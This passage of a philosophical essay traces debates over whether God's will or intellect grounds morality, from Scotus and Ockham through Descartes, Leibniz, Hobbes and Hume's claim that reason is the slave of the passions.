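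Broadie goes further and says that Scotus's view is "hardly voluntarism at all". He points out that, for Scotus, nobody can will something without first thinking of it, and the intellect's judgements influence the will. Scotus even says that it is difficult, though not impossible, for the will not to be inclined towards the final judgement of practical reason. Broadie is right that the will, as Scotus describes it, does not ignore reason. But Scotus still holds that the will can go against reason's final judgement, a claim that Godfrey of Fontaines denied and Henry of Ghent defended, so by the standards of the Paris disputes he is clearly a voluntarist about the human will.

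Broadie's evidence about the will also does little to settle where the commandments get their authority, and on that question he concedes a good deal to Williams. He accepts that God could have issued different commandments, perhaps even incompatible ones to beings like us in another world, as long as God did not command them to hate him. Broadie adds that God *could* issue commandments unsuited to the people who had to live by them, but *would* not. This qualification matters because it gives God a settled tendency to make laws that fit us. But if God could really act against this tendency, the fit between the commandments and human nature does not fully explain why he chose them.

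I therefore think Williams is right that God's will ultimately determines most of the moral law, at least where Scotus discusses the commandments directly. But God may still have had reasons for his choice. The commandments' harmony with human nature is a reason to choose them, but it does not require him to, much like the reasons Aquinas gave for God's choice of this world.

### How could anyone know the moral law?

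In *Scotus, Freedom and the Power of Intellect*, another of the Gifford Lectures, Broadie explains why so many people have accused Scotus of irrationalism. If an act is good only because God has commanded it, then it seems that people have to learn how to live from the Bible and can't work it out by reasoning. Scotus did not accept this consequence. Saint Paul wrote that he would not have known that coveting was sinful if the law had not said so, and some people concluded that the commandment could not be natural law. Scotus replied that corrupt people needed to be told that coveting was wrong because they had failed to recognise it.

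His reply is easier to understand on Wolter's or Broadie's reading. If the commandments fit human nature, people can learn something about them by studying human nature. Williams has to explain how reason could discover God's free decision. He suggests that God gives people moral intuitions that match his commands, which is how he understands the biblical saying that God writes his law on our hearts. His later chapter *Duns Scotus, intuitionism, and the third sense of ‘natural law’* (2021) returns to the problem.

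The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these intuitions would mislead people whenever God granted a dispensation. Abraham presumably had the intuition that he should not kill Isaac. But everyone who thinks Abraham was right to obey faces this problem, including Aquinas. On Aquinas's account, Abraham could not have seen by looking at Isaac that his death had become due. On both accounts, Abraham had to learn from God that this case was different. Williams's suggestion is a plausible enough account of how people would know the ordinary rules. Its weakness is that it makes moral knowledge depend on God having arranged our minds to agree with his choices, whereas Scotus seems to think we can see for ourselves how well the commandments fit.

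### Exceptions, goodness and obligation

Earlier readers tended to combine Scotus's claim that the commandments about other people are contingent with his claim that they are not universal. *Scotus and God's Arbitrary Will* (Borland and Hillman, 2017) tries to separate his reasons for each. A law is contingent if it could have been otherwise, and it is not universal if it has exceptions. A country might require everyone without exception to drive on the left, but the law would still be contingent, because the country could have chosen the right. Conversely, it might be a necessary truth that killing is wrong unless God commands it. The prohibition on killing would then have exceptions, but God could not have made it otherwise.

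Given this distinction, the story of Abraham shows at most that "do not kill" has an exception. To show that God could have made a world in which people had no general duty not to kill, Scotus needs his argument from God's freedom. Borland and Hillman also stress that he calls these commandments natural law, and they deny that he reduces them to rules that God simply laid down. They are right that he uses the term, but that doesn't settle how much the commandments' fit with human nature explains.

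The dissertation *The ethics and voluntarism of John Duns Scotus* reads Scotus as separating goodness from rightness. A thing or an act is good because it is complete, whatever God wills about it, but in some cases God's will can make a wrong act permissible or a permissible act wrong. This would make Scotus similar to Robert Adams and other present-day voluntarists. It would also explain how Scotus could write both the eighteenth *Quodlibetal Question*, on what makes an act good, and the passages about law on which Williams relies. The explanation is attractive, but it seems that a person ought to be free to do an act that is complete in every way, and it is not obvious how God could make such an act wrong without making it less complete.

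Kemp (2024), in *John Duns Scotus' (Non)Naturalism about Goodness*, argues that Scotus thought being and goodness are formally distinct. Two things are formally distinct, in Scotus's sense, if they differ in what they are but are really the same thing, so that neither can exist without the other. Scotus thought this was also true of the intellect and the will. If Kemp is right about being and goodness, God does not first make something and then decide whether to make it good.

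*‘All is foreseen, and freedom of choice is granted’* tries to reconcile Wolter and Williams by finding, in Scotus's account of God's power, a barrier against using that power arbitrarily. In *Selected Writings on Ethics*, a review of Williams's translations, Kent (2017) doubts that the newly available texts will end the dispute. Scotus died at about forty-two with much of his work unrevised, and Kent notes that Williams often had to correct the Latin before translating it.

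If Kemp and the dissertation are right about goodness, Williams's claim that God's will determines the goodness of almost everything is too strong, even if he is right about the commandments. God's command to kill Isaac would have changed only what Abraham ought to do, not how good Isaac's life was.

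## Could God command someone to hate him? William of Ockham

Scotus thought God could change almost any moral law, but could not make it right for people to hate him. William of Ockham (c. 1287–1347), an English Franciscan of the next generation, questioned even this limit. He began lecturing on Lombard's *Sentences* in 1317, and in 1324 he had to go to the papal court at Avignon to answer charges of heresy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*, the Church never officially condemned his views.

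### Hatred without sin

In the second book of his lectures (question 15), Ockham says that people could even earn merit by theft, adultery and hatred of God if God commanded these acts. In the fourth book (question 16), he again says that hating God could be a right act if God commanded it.

In *Ockham's Philosophical Theology*, Kilcullen explains that for Ockham an act is a sin because the person has an obligation not to do it, not because of anything in the act itself. A woman's hatred of God, for example, is a real state of her will, but the same hatred could exist without being a sin if she had no obligation to avoid it. Ockham adds that love of God could likewise exist without being morally good.

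Ockham's theory of language also fits this view. He held that some words stand for one thing and bring another to mind. "Brave", for example, stands for brave people and brings their bravery to mind. "Theft" stands for taking something and implies that the taker had a duty not to take it. When God told the Israelites to carry off the Egyptians' silver, they had no such duty, so taking it was not theft. Aquinas's explanation relied on God's ownership of the silver, while Ockham's requires only God's command.

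Ockham held that God cannot sin, whatever he commands or causes, because nobody can put him under an obligation. He concluded that God could annihilate an innocent person or make a good person suffer forever, although that suffering would not properly be called punishment. God could even decide to give eternal life to people who were good on Tuesday and not to those who were good on Wednesday. Ockham thought these acts would involve no contradiction or injustice, but he did not expect God to do any of them.

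These premises support his claim about hatred in two steps. First, God can produce by himself anything that he normally produces through created causes. A human will can produce hatred of God, so God could produce the same hatred in a person directly, and neither God nor the person would have sinned. Second, every created will can conform to God's commands, so if God commanded someone to hate him, she could do so rightly. The second step assumes that God can command whatever he can cause, which is not obvious. For example, God could make a stone fly, but it would be odd to say that he could give it a duty to fly.

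The texts also need to be read with care. Ockham revised the first book of his lectures, but the second and fourth survive only as a listener's transcript. Braekman (2022), in *L'épineuse question de l'odium Dei chez André de Neufchâteau*, a French article on hatred of God, points out that Ockham put forward his conclusions in question 15 "without assertion". Scholastics often did this to test a thesis without officially endorsing it. Braekman thinks it would be excessive to infer that Ockham did not believe what he said, and a theologian certainly had reason to be cautious on this subject.

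### A command not to love God

A few years later Ockham discussed love of God again in his *Quodlibets*, disputations held in London that he revised at Avignon. *On Sin and Virtue*, an extract from the third *Quodlibet* (question 14), asks whether any act is necessarily virtuous. Most acts are not. Someone may set out for church with a good intention and keep walking with a bad one. A man who wickedly throws himself off a cliff may repent on the way down, and from then on he is falling against his will. But nobody can love God above everything else, and for his own sake, with a bad intention, so loving God in this way can never be a sin.

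Ockham then considers an objection. God could tell a woman to concentrate so hard on her studies that for an hour she could not think about him. If she loved him during that hour, she would be disobeying him, and her love would be a sin. Ockham replies that God could apparently give this command without contradiction, but that she could not then love him above everything.

1. To love God above everything is to love whatever he wants people to love. Someone who loves him in this way therefore does what he commands.
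2. Suppose the woman loves God above everything during the hour. She is then keeping his command.
3. But he has commanded her not to love him, so by loving him she is breaking it.
4. She would be both keeping the command and breaking it, which is impossible. So she cannot love God above everything during that hour.

She cannot sin by loving God above everything else, because in this case she cannot love him that way. Ockham says she could still feel a simple, natural love for God, which does not put him above everything else.

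The woman could fulfil a command not to love God by becoming absorbed in geometry. She might even have opened the book out of love for God. But she could not love him above everything while obeying the command, and for Ockham this love is what makes an act perfectly virtuous.

A command to hate God is harder to fulfil, because she has to turn her will against him and cannot just think about something else. If she does this because he commanded it and his commands matter to her more than anything, she loves him above everything and does not really hate him. If she hates him for another reason, perhaps because her child has died, she does what he commanded but is not obeying him. An officer who ordered a soldier to despise all his orders would cause a similar difficulty.

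The *Quodlibet* does not flatly contradict the earlier lectures. They may be right that a woman whom God had commanded to hate him would not sin by doing so, because she would have no obligation not to hate him. God could even reward her, since Ockham thought that an act earns eternal life only if God chooses to accept it. But she could not hate God out of loving obedience, so her hatred could not be fully virtuous.

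### Intellect, will and right reason

Two other parts of Ockham's thought make it harder to call him a voluntarist about God. First, he rejected Scotus's formal distinction between God's intellect and will, and the order Scotus had found within God's eternal choice. Ockham held that God's intellect, will, wisdom and justice are all simply God, and that we have separate words for them only because we also use those words for human beings, in whom understanding something and willing it are different acts.

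Ockham therefore cannot literally mean that God's will makes moral laws and his intellect then learns of them, or the reverse.

Two later Paris theologians explained what remains of voluntarism if God's mind is undivided. Idziak (2021), in *God's Will as the Foundation of Morality*, reports that Pierre d'Ailly, lecturing in 1377, thought it equally true to call God's will or God's intellect the moral law. He still found it more proper to call the will the law, because whatever God wills to be binding is binding, while God knows many things that bind nobody, including people's sins. For d'Ailly this was a point about how we use words, not about a division in God. His student Jean Gerson said that neither reason nor will comes first in God, and that an obligation requires both.

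The second complication is the large role Ockham gave to right reason, meaning correct judgement about what to do. He described five stages of moral virtue. At the lowest, someone wills an act because right reason calls for it. At the second, she would do so even if it meant dying. At the third, she acts only because reason requires it, and at the fourth only for love of God. The fifth adds heroism beyond what the others demand. Since the fifth can follow directly from the third, a person can be heroically virtuous without acting for love of God. Ockham also thought pagans could be virtuous, and according to Kilcullen he held they could even love God above everything.

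Reason also supplies moral principles. Ockham thought it self-evident that people should repay those who have helped them and should help someone who would otherwise die of need. Other principles come from experience. God commands people to follow their reason even when it is mistaken, provided they could not have corrected the mistake.

### A divine command theory?

Scholars disagree about how these views fit together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham* calls his ethics a divine command theory. In 1973 Robert Adams used Ockham's remark about theft and hatred to illustrate the unmodified version of that theory, which Adams wanted to improve. On this reading, people have a duty to follow reason because God commanded it, and he could have commanded something else. Ockham gives this reading some support when he says that certain obligations hold under God's present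 arrangements.

Kilcullen thinks Ockham's ethics has two parts. "Positive" morality consists of what someone with authority has laid down, such as God's laws and human laws. "Non-positive" morality does not depend on any command, and one of its principles is that people should love and obey God. If God commands something that would otherwise be wrong, this principle outweighs the usual rule. A court summons may similarly outweigh a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but that does not mean promises bind people only because courts allow them to. So the fact that God's command can override any moral rule does not show that his command created all the rules.

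*Natural Law and Moral Omnipotence*, a 2006 chapter on the same tension, also finds both divine commands and a demonstrative science of morals in Ockham's academic works. The chapter presents its attempt to combine them as partly a reconstruction, because Ockham did not combine them very neatly himself.

Kwasniewski (2004), in *William of Ockham and the Metaphysical Roots of Natural Law*, objects that the second part depends on the first, since right reason in Ockham's system has authority only because God wills it to. If so, it hardly matters how much Ockham says about reason and virtue, because all of it could have been different. Kwasniewski is a follower of Aquinas and a hostile critic who considers Ockham more revolutionary than Hobbes or Nietzsche, but his objection is serious.

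But it has trouble with the duty to obey God. If this duty exists only because God commanded it, we can ask why anyone had to obey that command, and a further command would raise the same question. A divine command theorist can reply that having a duty just means being under God's command, so no further reason is needed. But Ockham gives one: people should love God above everything because God is the highest good. This is a claim about what God is like, which no command could have made true. So Kilcullen's reading fits most of Ockham's ethics better.

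The two-part reading fits the claim about hatred less well. If God's commands have authority because people should love him above everything, then a command to hate him undermines the basis for its own authority. On the command theory, God could abolish the duty to love him as easily as any other, and the only problem would be the logical one about obeying out of love. The *Quodlibet* therefore suits the two-part reading, and the earlier lectures suit the command theory. Ockham may have changed his mind, or he may not have noticed the tension between the texts.

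In *William of Ockham and the odium Dei*, Gatto (2015) goes further than Kilcullen and argues that God's will must comply with both the principle of non-contradiction and his own moral nature, even about hatred. The *Quodlibet* shows that Ockham took contradiction seriously. But a God who could give eternal life to people who were good on Tuesday and withhold it from those who were good on Wednesday does not seem to have a moral nature that restricts how he treats people, and Kilcullen finds no such restriction in Ockham's theology.

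### Andrew of Neufchâteau and Gregory of Rimini

Andrew of Neufchâteau, a Franciscan who lectured at Paris in 1358 and 1359, answered the grounding question more plainly than Ockham had. Idziak calls his position purely voluntarist. Andrew argued that an act is good only because God wills it to be, and that God never wills this because the act is good by nature or because his intellect has already judged it good.

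Andrew took several of his arguments from the English theologian Thomas Bradwardine. One is that God's reason does not depend on any creature, so it could not have been otherwise. If reason directed God's will, everything God does would therefore be necessary, and he could not have made anything better than he did. This was Abelard's conclusion, and Andrew thought it plainly unacceptable. But the argument works only if reason always picks out a single option, which Aquinas had denied.

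Another argument starts from human choices. Suppose a judge may pardon one of two condemned prisoners who do not differ in any relevant way. She has no reason to choose one over the other, but her choice is just. Andrew concluded that an act of will can be just without direction from reason, and that this must also be true of God. The example does not fully support that conclusion. The judge's will decides which prisoner goes free, but her decision is just because the prisoners have equal claims and she has the authority to pardon one of them, and her will did not make either of these things true.

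Later writers, including Francisco Suárez and Ralph Cudworth in the seventeenth century, named Andrew alongside Ockham as an extreme voluntarist. Cudworth took both to mean that any act would become good if God commanded it. Braekman argues that this is wrong about Andrew, who held that God cannot command anyone to hate him. For Andrew, an imperative sentence is a command only if it creates an obligation. God can no more oblige people to act against their nature as creatures than he can oblige a stone to think. A command to despise God out of respect for his law would also be contradictory.

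Andrew did allow that God might cause a feeling of hatred towards God in someone's will. He said he was only exploring the idea, because the theologians at Paris had condemned a similar claim by John of Mirecourt, a Cistercian, in 1347. The person would be passive, moved like an animal, and would not have sinned. But because she was passive, Andrew said, she would not hate God in the strict sense, which requires a free decision to reject him. Andrew relied more than Ockham on God's will to explain why things are good, yet he accepted a limit on God's commands that Ockham's early lectures had denied. If Braekman is right, a person can think that God's will is the source of all moral value and still think there are things God could not make obligatory.

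Gregory of Rimini, an Augustinian friar who lectured at Paris in the 1340s, took the opposite side on the source of morality. He distinguished a law that indicates what people should do from one that commands them to do it, and he thought that sin is action against right reason. He argued that reason's authority did not come from God's will, because someone who acted against right human or angelic reason would still sin even if God did not exist or God's reason were mistaken, though he believed both were impossible. Even if no right reason existed anywhere, he held, it would be a sin to act against what right reason would require if it did exist.

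Supposing something impossible can help to identify an explanation. A mathematician who says that seven would still be prime if nobody had ever counted is pointing out that counting does not make it prime. Gregory was making the same kind of point about wrongdoing. His answer to Plato's question in the *Euthyphro* is that God forbids wrong acts because they are wrong. But he leaves it rather unclear why the judgements of a reason that belongs to nobody should bind anyone. Andrew avoids this difficulty by saying that a real person, God, issues the law, but then he cannot say that God had a moral reason for issuing it.

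Muslim theologians had argued over the same question centuries earlier. The Mu'tazilites, a school that began in eighth-century Basra, held that reason can recognise lying and injustice as wrong. One of them, 'Abd al-Jabbar (died 1025), argued that God never does wrong because he knows what is wrong and needs nothing he could gain by doing it. Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari (died about 935), who had left the Mu'tazilites and whose followers became known as Ash'arites, held that lying is wrong only because God has declared it wrong, and would be good if God declared it good. He reasoned much as Ockham later did: people do wrong when they cross a limit that someone has set for them, and nobody sets limits for God. A well-known story makes fun of the Mu'tazilites who thought that God must do what is best for each person. When a child in heaven asks why he did not live long enough to earn a higher place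 there, God answers that he would have grown up to be a sinner, and a man in hell then asks why God did not let him die as a child too.

### Can anyone rely on God's order?

Critics object that if God has no moral reason for his commands, morality is arbitrary, both because God might change the rules tomorrow and because there was no good reason for them in the first place.

Ockham's defenders answer the first complaint with the distinction between absolute and ordained power. Ockham insisted that God "can do nothing inordinately", so everything God does belongs to the order he has chosen. God could have made hatred of himself a duty by his absolute power, but that does not make it likely that he will.

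God's order is less reassuring than it seems, because it already includes miracles, the replacement of the Old Testament's law by the New Testament's, and particular commands that override the usual moral rules. Scholars are not sure whether Ockham thought of the order as a set of general laws or as a complete plan that includes individual events. If it is a complete plan, then anything God did tomorrow would turn out to have been part of it, so knowing that God never departs from the plan would not help us predict what he will do.

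Some historians reply that once God has chosen an order, he binds himself to keep it. Kilcullen has not found this claim in Ockham, and comments that God can, it seems, freely "unchoose" what he has freely chosen. Ockham could appeal to what God has revealed, since he thought God's word can justify a belief. But he also thought God has the power to make people believe falsehoods. A believer may still trust God to keep his promises, but Ockham does not prove that God must keep them.

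The second complaint would remain even if the order never changed. The alphabet has kept roughly the same order for a very long time, yet there is no deep reason for B to come before C. In writing about Gabriel Biel, a fifteenth-century follower of Ockham, the historian Heiko Oberman replied that God's will cannot act without wisdom because it is identical with his wisdom, even if people cannot see what that wisdom is. Idziak thinks that d'Ailly and Gerson had a similar advantage over Andrew because they did not separate God's will from the rest of him.

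Oberman's reply corrects the picture of a God whose will commands without guidance from his intellect. But it doesn't explain what makes one set of commands wiser than another. If commanding kindness is wise because of what kindness is, then the command has a reason that does not come from God's choice, and Gregory was right. If there is no reason to prefer kindness until God chooses it, then calling his choice wise adds nothing to saying that he made it. The two-part reading of Ockham does better here, because it holds that some moral principles are self-evident and that God's commands are not the source of all morality. But Ockham still has to say that God could override those principles without a moral reason.

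### Does Ockham's God ignore the good?

If Anna finds a wallet, judges that she should return it, and keeps the money, she ignores a good she knows. God would do the same if he knew that cruelty was wrong for him and commanded it anyway. On the command theory this cannot happen, because until God has willed something there is no right or wrong for him to know. He knows every fact, but none of them is about what he ought to do. Descartes later extended this view to logic, but Ockham did not, so for Ockham there are truths that God did not choose, though they concern only what is possible.

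On the two-part reading, God knows some moral principles that he did not create, such as that people should help those who would otherwise die. But these principles are about what humans should do. If God commanded a woman to let someone starve, he would know that his command had removed her duty to help. He would not be breaking any rule that applied to him.

The command to hate God comes closest to ignoring a good. God knows that he is the highest good, whatever anyone wills, so he would be telling someone to reject what most deserves love. Ockham can say that this would wrong nobody, because God does not owe it to himself or to anyone else to be loved. But God would still be choosing against a good that he sees perfectly well. Whether such a God is conceivable therefore depends partly on whether seeing how good something is gives a mind a reason to respond to it, apart from any obligation.

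Ockham's view of the human will is clearer. He held that people can reject their own happiness, choose evil as evil, and hate God even while seeing him directly. He appealed to experience as evidence of this freedom, but that evidence doesn't cover the last case, because nobody who has argued about it has seen God directly.

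## From God's will to human desire: Descartes, Leibniz and Hume

When Bostrom discusses the orthogonality thesis, he mentions the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), not Scotus or Ockham. Hume argued that reasoning alone can never make anyone want anything. This resembles the voluntarists' claim that knowing the good does not settle what the will chooses, but the resemblance does not show that Hume inherited the idea from them. In the roughly four hundred years between Ockham and Hume, philosophers made even bolder claims about God's will, and then used similar ideas to explain human desire.

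### Could God have made a different mathematics?

On 15 April 1630 René Descartes wrote to the friar Marin Mersenne that God laid down the truths of mathematics, and that they depend on God as much as everything else he created (translated in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes*, 2013). Descartes said that to deny this was to think of God as the pagans thought of Jupiter, who was subject to the Fates. He compared God to a king making laws for his kingdom, and said that God put these truths into our minds, as a king would write his laws on his subjects' hearts if he could.

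Descartes went further than Scotus and Ockham. In a letter of 27 May, he says that nothing forced God to create the eternal truths, and that God was as free to make the radii of a circle unequal as he was not to create the world. Scotus's God understands every necessary truth before his will chooses anything, and Ockham's God can do whatever involves no contradiction but does not decide what is contradictory.

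Descartes knew that nobody can imagine such a circle. He answered that we can know God has this power without grasping it, just as we can touch a mountain but not put our arms around it. He also did not expect mathematics to change. God could change its truths if his will could change, but Descartes thought that God's will was as unchanging as those truths.

The mountain analogy explains how someone could accept the doctrine without being able to picture what it allows, but it is harder to say exactly what they would be accepting. If God's choice settled what is possible, then a circle with unequal radii was not possible before he chose. The doctrine is easier to defend if it means only that nothing made God choose the geometry we have.

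Gousmett (2023), in *Descartes Theory of Contingency*, writes that the doctrine horrified Descartes's contemporaries. Descartes seems to have expected trouble, since he encouraged Mersenne to tell people about it but asked not to be named. He planned to discuss it in a treatise on physics, as Frankfurt (2009) notes in *Descartes on the Creation of the Eternal Truths*, so his interest in it was not mainly moral.

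Descartes did apply it to goodness later, in a passage that Adams (2004) translates in *Voluntarism and the Shape of a History*. He says that God's works, which Genesis calls very good, are good because God willed to make them so. Adams calls this the most extreme kind of voluntarism. For Descartes, no reason of any kind comes before God's will. A more moderate voluntarist could say that nothing has value until God wills it, but that God still has reasons for what he wills, because possible things already differ from one another.

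Descartes also told Mersenne that willing, understanding and creating are one thing in God, and that none of them comes first, even in how we think about him. Strictly, this makes Descartes no more a voluntarist than an intellectualist. Adams still thinks the voluntarist label is fair, because Descartes usually describes this single act as an act of will, and the comparison with a king supports Adams's view. On either reading, Descartes's God cannot see that something is good and fail to want it, because nothing is good before he wills it. So the doctrine answers the grounding question but gives no reason to think that any other mind would want what God has made good.

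### Leibniz on praise and reasons

Leibniz wrote his *Discourse on Metaphysics* in February 1686. In its second section, he attacks the view that God's works are good only because God made them. In a draft, he named Descartes as someone who thought that even geometry depends on God's will, but he deleted the name.

Leibniz begins with the same verse of Genesis, in which God looks at what he has made and finds it good, and draws the opposite conclusion. Leibniz argues that if things were good only because God made them, God would not have needed to look, because he already knew he had made them.

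Leibniz next argues that if goodness depends only on God's will, it is hard to see what we are praising God for. Suppose God makes a world in which parents love their children. On this view, a world in which they tortured their children would have been just as good if he had willed it, and he would have deserved the same praise. Scotus could reply that we should still thank God for treating us generously when he had no obligation to. That is a fair reply about gratitude, but we can be grateful for a gift without thinking that the giver chose well, and Leibniz wants to say that God chose well.

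Leibniz adds that if will takes the place of reason, justice becomes whatever pleases the most powerful, which is how tyrants define it. Aquinas had made the same complaint about the Roman maxim that what pleases the prince has the force of law. Leibniz never dropped the complaint, and in a summary printed with his *Theodicy* (1710) he warns that theologians who neglect God's goodness make God resemble a despot, though he also warns that neglecting God's greatness makes God resemble a human being.

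These arguments show at most that voluntarism gives an unattractive picture of God. Leibniz's last argument in the section is more fundamental. He says that every act of will seems to presuppose a reason for willing, and that this reason comes before the act. If so, no will can be the source of all reasons, because its first act would have had no reason. He concludes that the rules of goodness, like the truths of geometry, follow from God's understanding, which, like his essence, does not depend on his will.

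A voluntarist would reject the premise that every choice needs a reason. Anselm's devil willed what he did only because he willed it, and Andrew of Neufchâteau's judge pardons one of two prisoners without a reason to prefer him. Leibniz says that a choice without a reason seems impossible, but he argues in the next section that such a choice would not deserve praise. Even if the judge's choice deserves no praise, she could still make it.

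### The best possible world and necessity

If God needs a reason for every choice, he needs a reason for creating this world rather than another. Aquinas thought that God could choose a world without a decisive reason, and that he could always have made a better one. Leibniz denies both claims. He argues that God's work would be imperfect if he could have done better, just as an architect's would be. He concludes that God chose the most perfect world, which combines the simplest laws with the greatest variety of things and events.

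This assumes that one world is the best. Leibniz says that there can be no greatest number, and an opponent could say that there is likewise no best world. In the *Theodicy*, Leibniz answers that if no world were best, God would have had no reason to create one rather than another, and would have created nothing. Since a world exists, one possible world must be the best. The argument works only for someone who already agrees that God never chooses without a decisive reason, so it would not have persuaded Aquinas.

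Leibniz's position also brings back Abelard's problem:

1. God is necessarily perfect in wisdom and goodness.
2. A being with perfect wisdom and goodness chooses the best.
3. This world is the best possible one. God's understanding determines this, and his will could not have made it otherwise.
4. So God had to create this world, and nothing that happens in it could have been different.

Leibniz replies that God's choice is certain but not necessary. Something is absolutely necessary only if its opposite contains a contradiction, as a four-sided triangle does. God knew that Julius Caesar would cross the Rubicon, and anyone who understood Caesar completely could see why he would, but a Caesar who turned back would not be a contradiction. In the same way, God certainly rejects the less perfect worlds because they are imperfect, but they remain possible in themselves. In Leibniz's phrase, God's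 reasons "incline without necessitating". The theologian Antoine Arnauld, who received only a summary of the *Discourse*, immediately objected to this section.

The reply shows that other worlds are not contradictory, but step 4 is about whether God could have created one. Suppose the rules of a competition always give the prize to the tallest entrant. The idea of a shorter entrant holding the prize is not contradictory, but only the tallest can win under those rules. Leibniz says God freely decreed that he would always do what is most perfect. If God could have decreed something else, his goodness is less secure than Leibniz wants. If he could not, the decree does not make his choice of a world any less necessary.

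Leibniz does better when he defends this kind of necessity than when he tries to avoid it. He thinks that acting perfectly, as reason requires, is the highest kind of freedom, so God loses no freedom by being unable to choose a worse world. Adams therefore places him at the intellectualist extreme, opposite Descartes.

Leibniz says that human beings always do what appears best to them, but he attributes this to another of God's decrees, and he holds that truths which depend on such decrees are contingent. So even Leibniz, the most extreme intellectualist about God, does not think it contradictory for a person to judge one thing best and do another.

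### Hobbes and the last appetite

A generation before Leibniz, Thomas Hobbes tried to explain the will without giving the intellect any authority over it. In *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he starts from small movements inside the body. He calls a movement towards something an appetite and a movement away from it an aversion. He says that people call whatever they want good and whatever they hate evil, and that nothing is good or evil in itself.

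For Hobbes, deliberation is a series of appetites and aversions about the same thing, and the will is the last one before the action. When Anna finds the wallet, she wants the money, then fears that someone saw her, then hopes that nobody did, then pities the owner. If she returns the wallet while she pities the owner, that pity is her will. On this view, the will is an event rather than a power, and animals have it too, because their appetites and fears also alternate until they act.

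Hobbes knew that scholastic philosophers defined the will as a rational appetite, and he objected that nobody could then act voluntarily against reason. This objection is too quick against Aquinas, who meant only that people will what seems good to them, as the money does to the thief. But Hobbes's own definition leaves out a faculty of will, which both medieval sides believed in. On his definition, Anna has no faculty that follows her judgement, and none that can step back from her desires and choose among them.

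Anna can still use her intelligence. Hobbes says that the person who best foresees the consequences of an action deliberates best. If Anna were cleverer, she would notice more of what might follow from keeping the wallet, and each consequence might stir another desire or fear. But she could not use her cleverness to work out which consequences to care about.

### Hume on reason and desire

Hume supplied the argument for this last point in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He opposes the common view that reason and passion conflict and that people ought to follow reason. By passions he means desires as well as emotions.

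Hume says there are two kinds of reasoning, and that neither can produce a desire by itself. One kind concerns relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, but the sum does not make him want to pay. The other kind concerns causes and effects. Learning that a medicine cures a disease will make a woman want the medicine only if she already wants to be cured.

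Hume concludes that reason cannot resist a passion either. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and if reason could produce one, it could also move someone to act when no desire stood in the way. When people say that reason has overcome a passion, another passion must have done so. This is why Hume says that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions".

Hume's other argument is that a belief represents the world and can be false, while a passion represents nothing. He says his anger refers to other things no more than his being over five feet tall does. This is hard to believe, because a woman whose neighbour steals her dinner is angry with him about the theft, while her height is not about anything. But Hume needs only the weaker claim that anger does not describe the neighbour in the way a belief does, so it cannot be false in the way a belief can.

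Hume allows that a desire may depend on a mistake. Someone may want a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. He may also want something as a means to an end that it will not bring about. In both cases the desire disappears once he corrects the mistake. A very intelligent person would therefore lose many desires that a foolish one keeps. But if a desire does not depend on any mistake, correcting mistakes will not remove it.

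Hume says it is "not contrary to reason" for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. The man might know exactly how many people would die and how little the scratch would hurt. Hume says the same of a man who would accept his own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort, so he is not defending selfishness. He does not expect to meet such people, since he argues in *Of liberty and necessity*, from the same part of the *Treatise*, that human motives are as regular as the ripening of fruit.

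An intellectualist would object that Hume's list of what reason can discover leaves out what is good. Aquinas and Godfrey of Fontaines thought that the intellect discovers this too. On their view, a sick woman comes to want health because she sees that it is good. Hume would say that she thinks of health as good because illness is unpleasant and she already wants to be rid of it. Her case cannot show who is right, since almost everyone both wants health and thinks it good. If Hume is right that reason discovers only causes and relations between ideas, his conclusion follows, but he gives little argument against a third kind of discovery.

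Hume explains why people think that reason moves them. Some desires are so calm that we hardly feel them, and we mistake them for reasoning. His examples include benevolence, love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good "consider'd merely as such". This last desire closely resembles what Aquinas called the will. Aquinas thought it belonged to any mind that could understand the good, whereas Hume counts it among the passions that human beings happen to have.

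### What happened to the free will?

Like Hume, the voluntarist Scotus thought that two people can know all the same things and choose differently. But Scotus also thought that, with the same knowledge and desires, Anna could either return the wallet or keep it, because her will determines itself. Hume thought that if her knowledge, character and circumstances were the same, she would choose differently only if her desires were different.

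Hume takes two terms for freedom from the scholastics. He accepts liberty of spontaneity, which means that nobody forces a person to act. Liberty of indifference would mean that nothing causes the choice, and he thinks this would be mere chance. Olivi and Ockham had appealed to our experience of being able to choose either way. Hume admits that we have this experience but thinks it misleads us. He argues that if someone doubts our freedom, we may do something odd to prove it, but then the desire to prove it caused what we did.

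Hume describes a prisoner who wants to escape and sees that the jailer is as much an obstacle as the walls. The prisoner would rather work on the stone than on the jailer, because the jailer is even less likely to give way. Hume also thinks that morality needs this regularity, since laws use rewards and punishments on the assumption that motives affect what people do. Buridan, by contrast, had believed in an undetermined will partly because he thought morality would collapse without it.

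Scotus's imaginary angel, which has only the affection for advantage, is therefore the medieval example closest to a person as Hume describes her. But Scotus described the angel to illustrate a will that is not free. Hume also allows many basic desires, whereas the angel has only the desire for happiness. Hume's people may care about their children, revenge or a stranger's comfort for its own sake.

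### Did Hume inherit anything from the voluntarists?

J. B. Schneewind's *The Invention of Autonomy* (1998), which follows moral philosophy up to Immanuel Kant at the end of the eighteenth century, makes the main case for a continuous history. According to a review in The Christian Century, one of its central themes is that early modern moralists were still asking whether God is primarily goodness, which people can share in by knowing it, or primarily a will that imposes morality on them. The review connects the first view with Aquinas and the second with Scotus and Ockham.

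Adams, discussing Schneewind's book, shows how the second view could lead away from God. John Locke (1632–1704) defined moral good and evil by whether an action conforms to a law that a lawmaker backs with rewards and punishments. The lawmaker could be God, but also the state or public opinion. Francis Hutcheson, an older contemporary of Hume, then defined right and wrong by human feelings of approval and disapproval. God still had a part because he had decided which feelings to give us. Schneewind compares this moral sense to God's will in the work of the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, since each creates moral qualities rather than finding them already there. Hume is part of this development because he also traced morality to human feeling.

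The story is plausible, but it concerns the grounding question, while Hume's argument about the scratched finger is about motivation. Even on the grounding question, Adams has to extend the word "voluntarism" to include Hume, because feelings of approval may not belong to the will. The comparison with Pufendorf's God is Schneewind's own, so it shows that the two theories are similar, but not that one came from the other.

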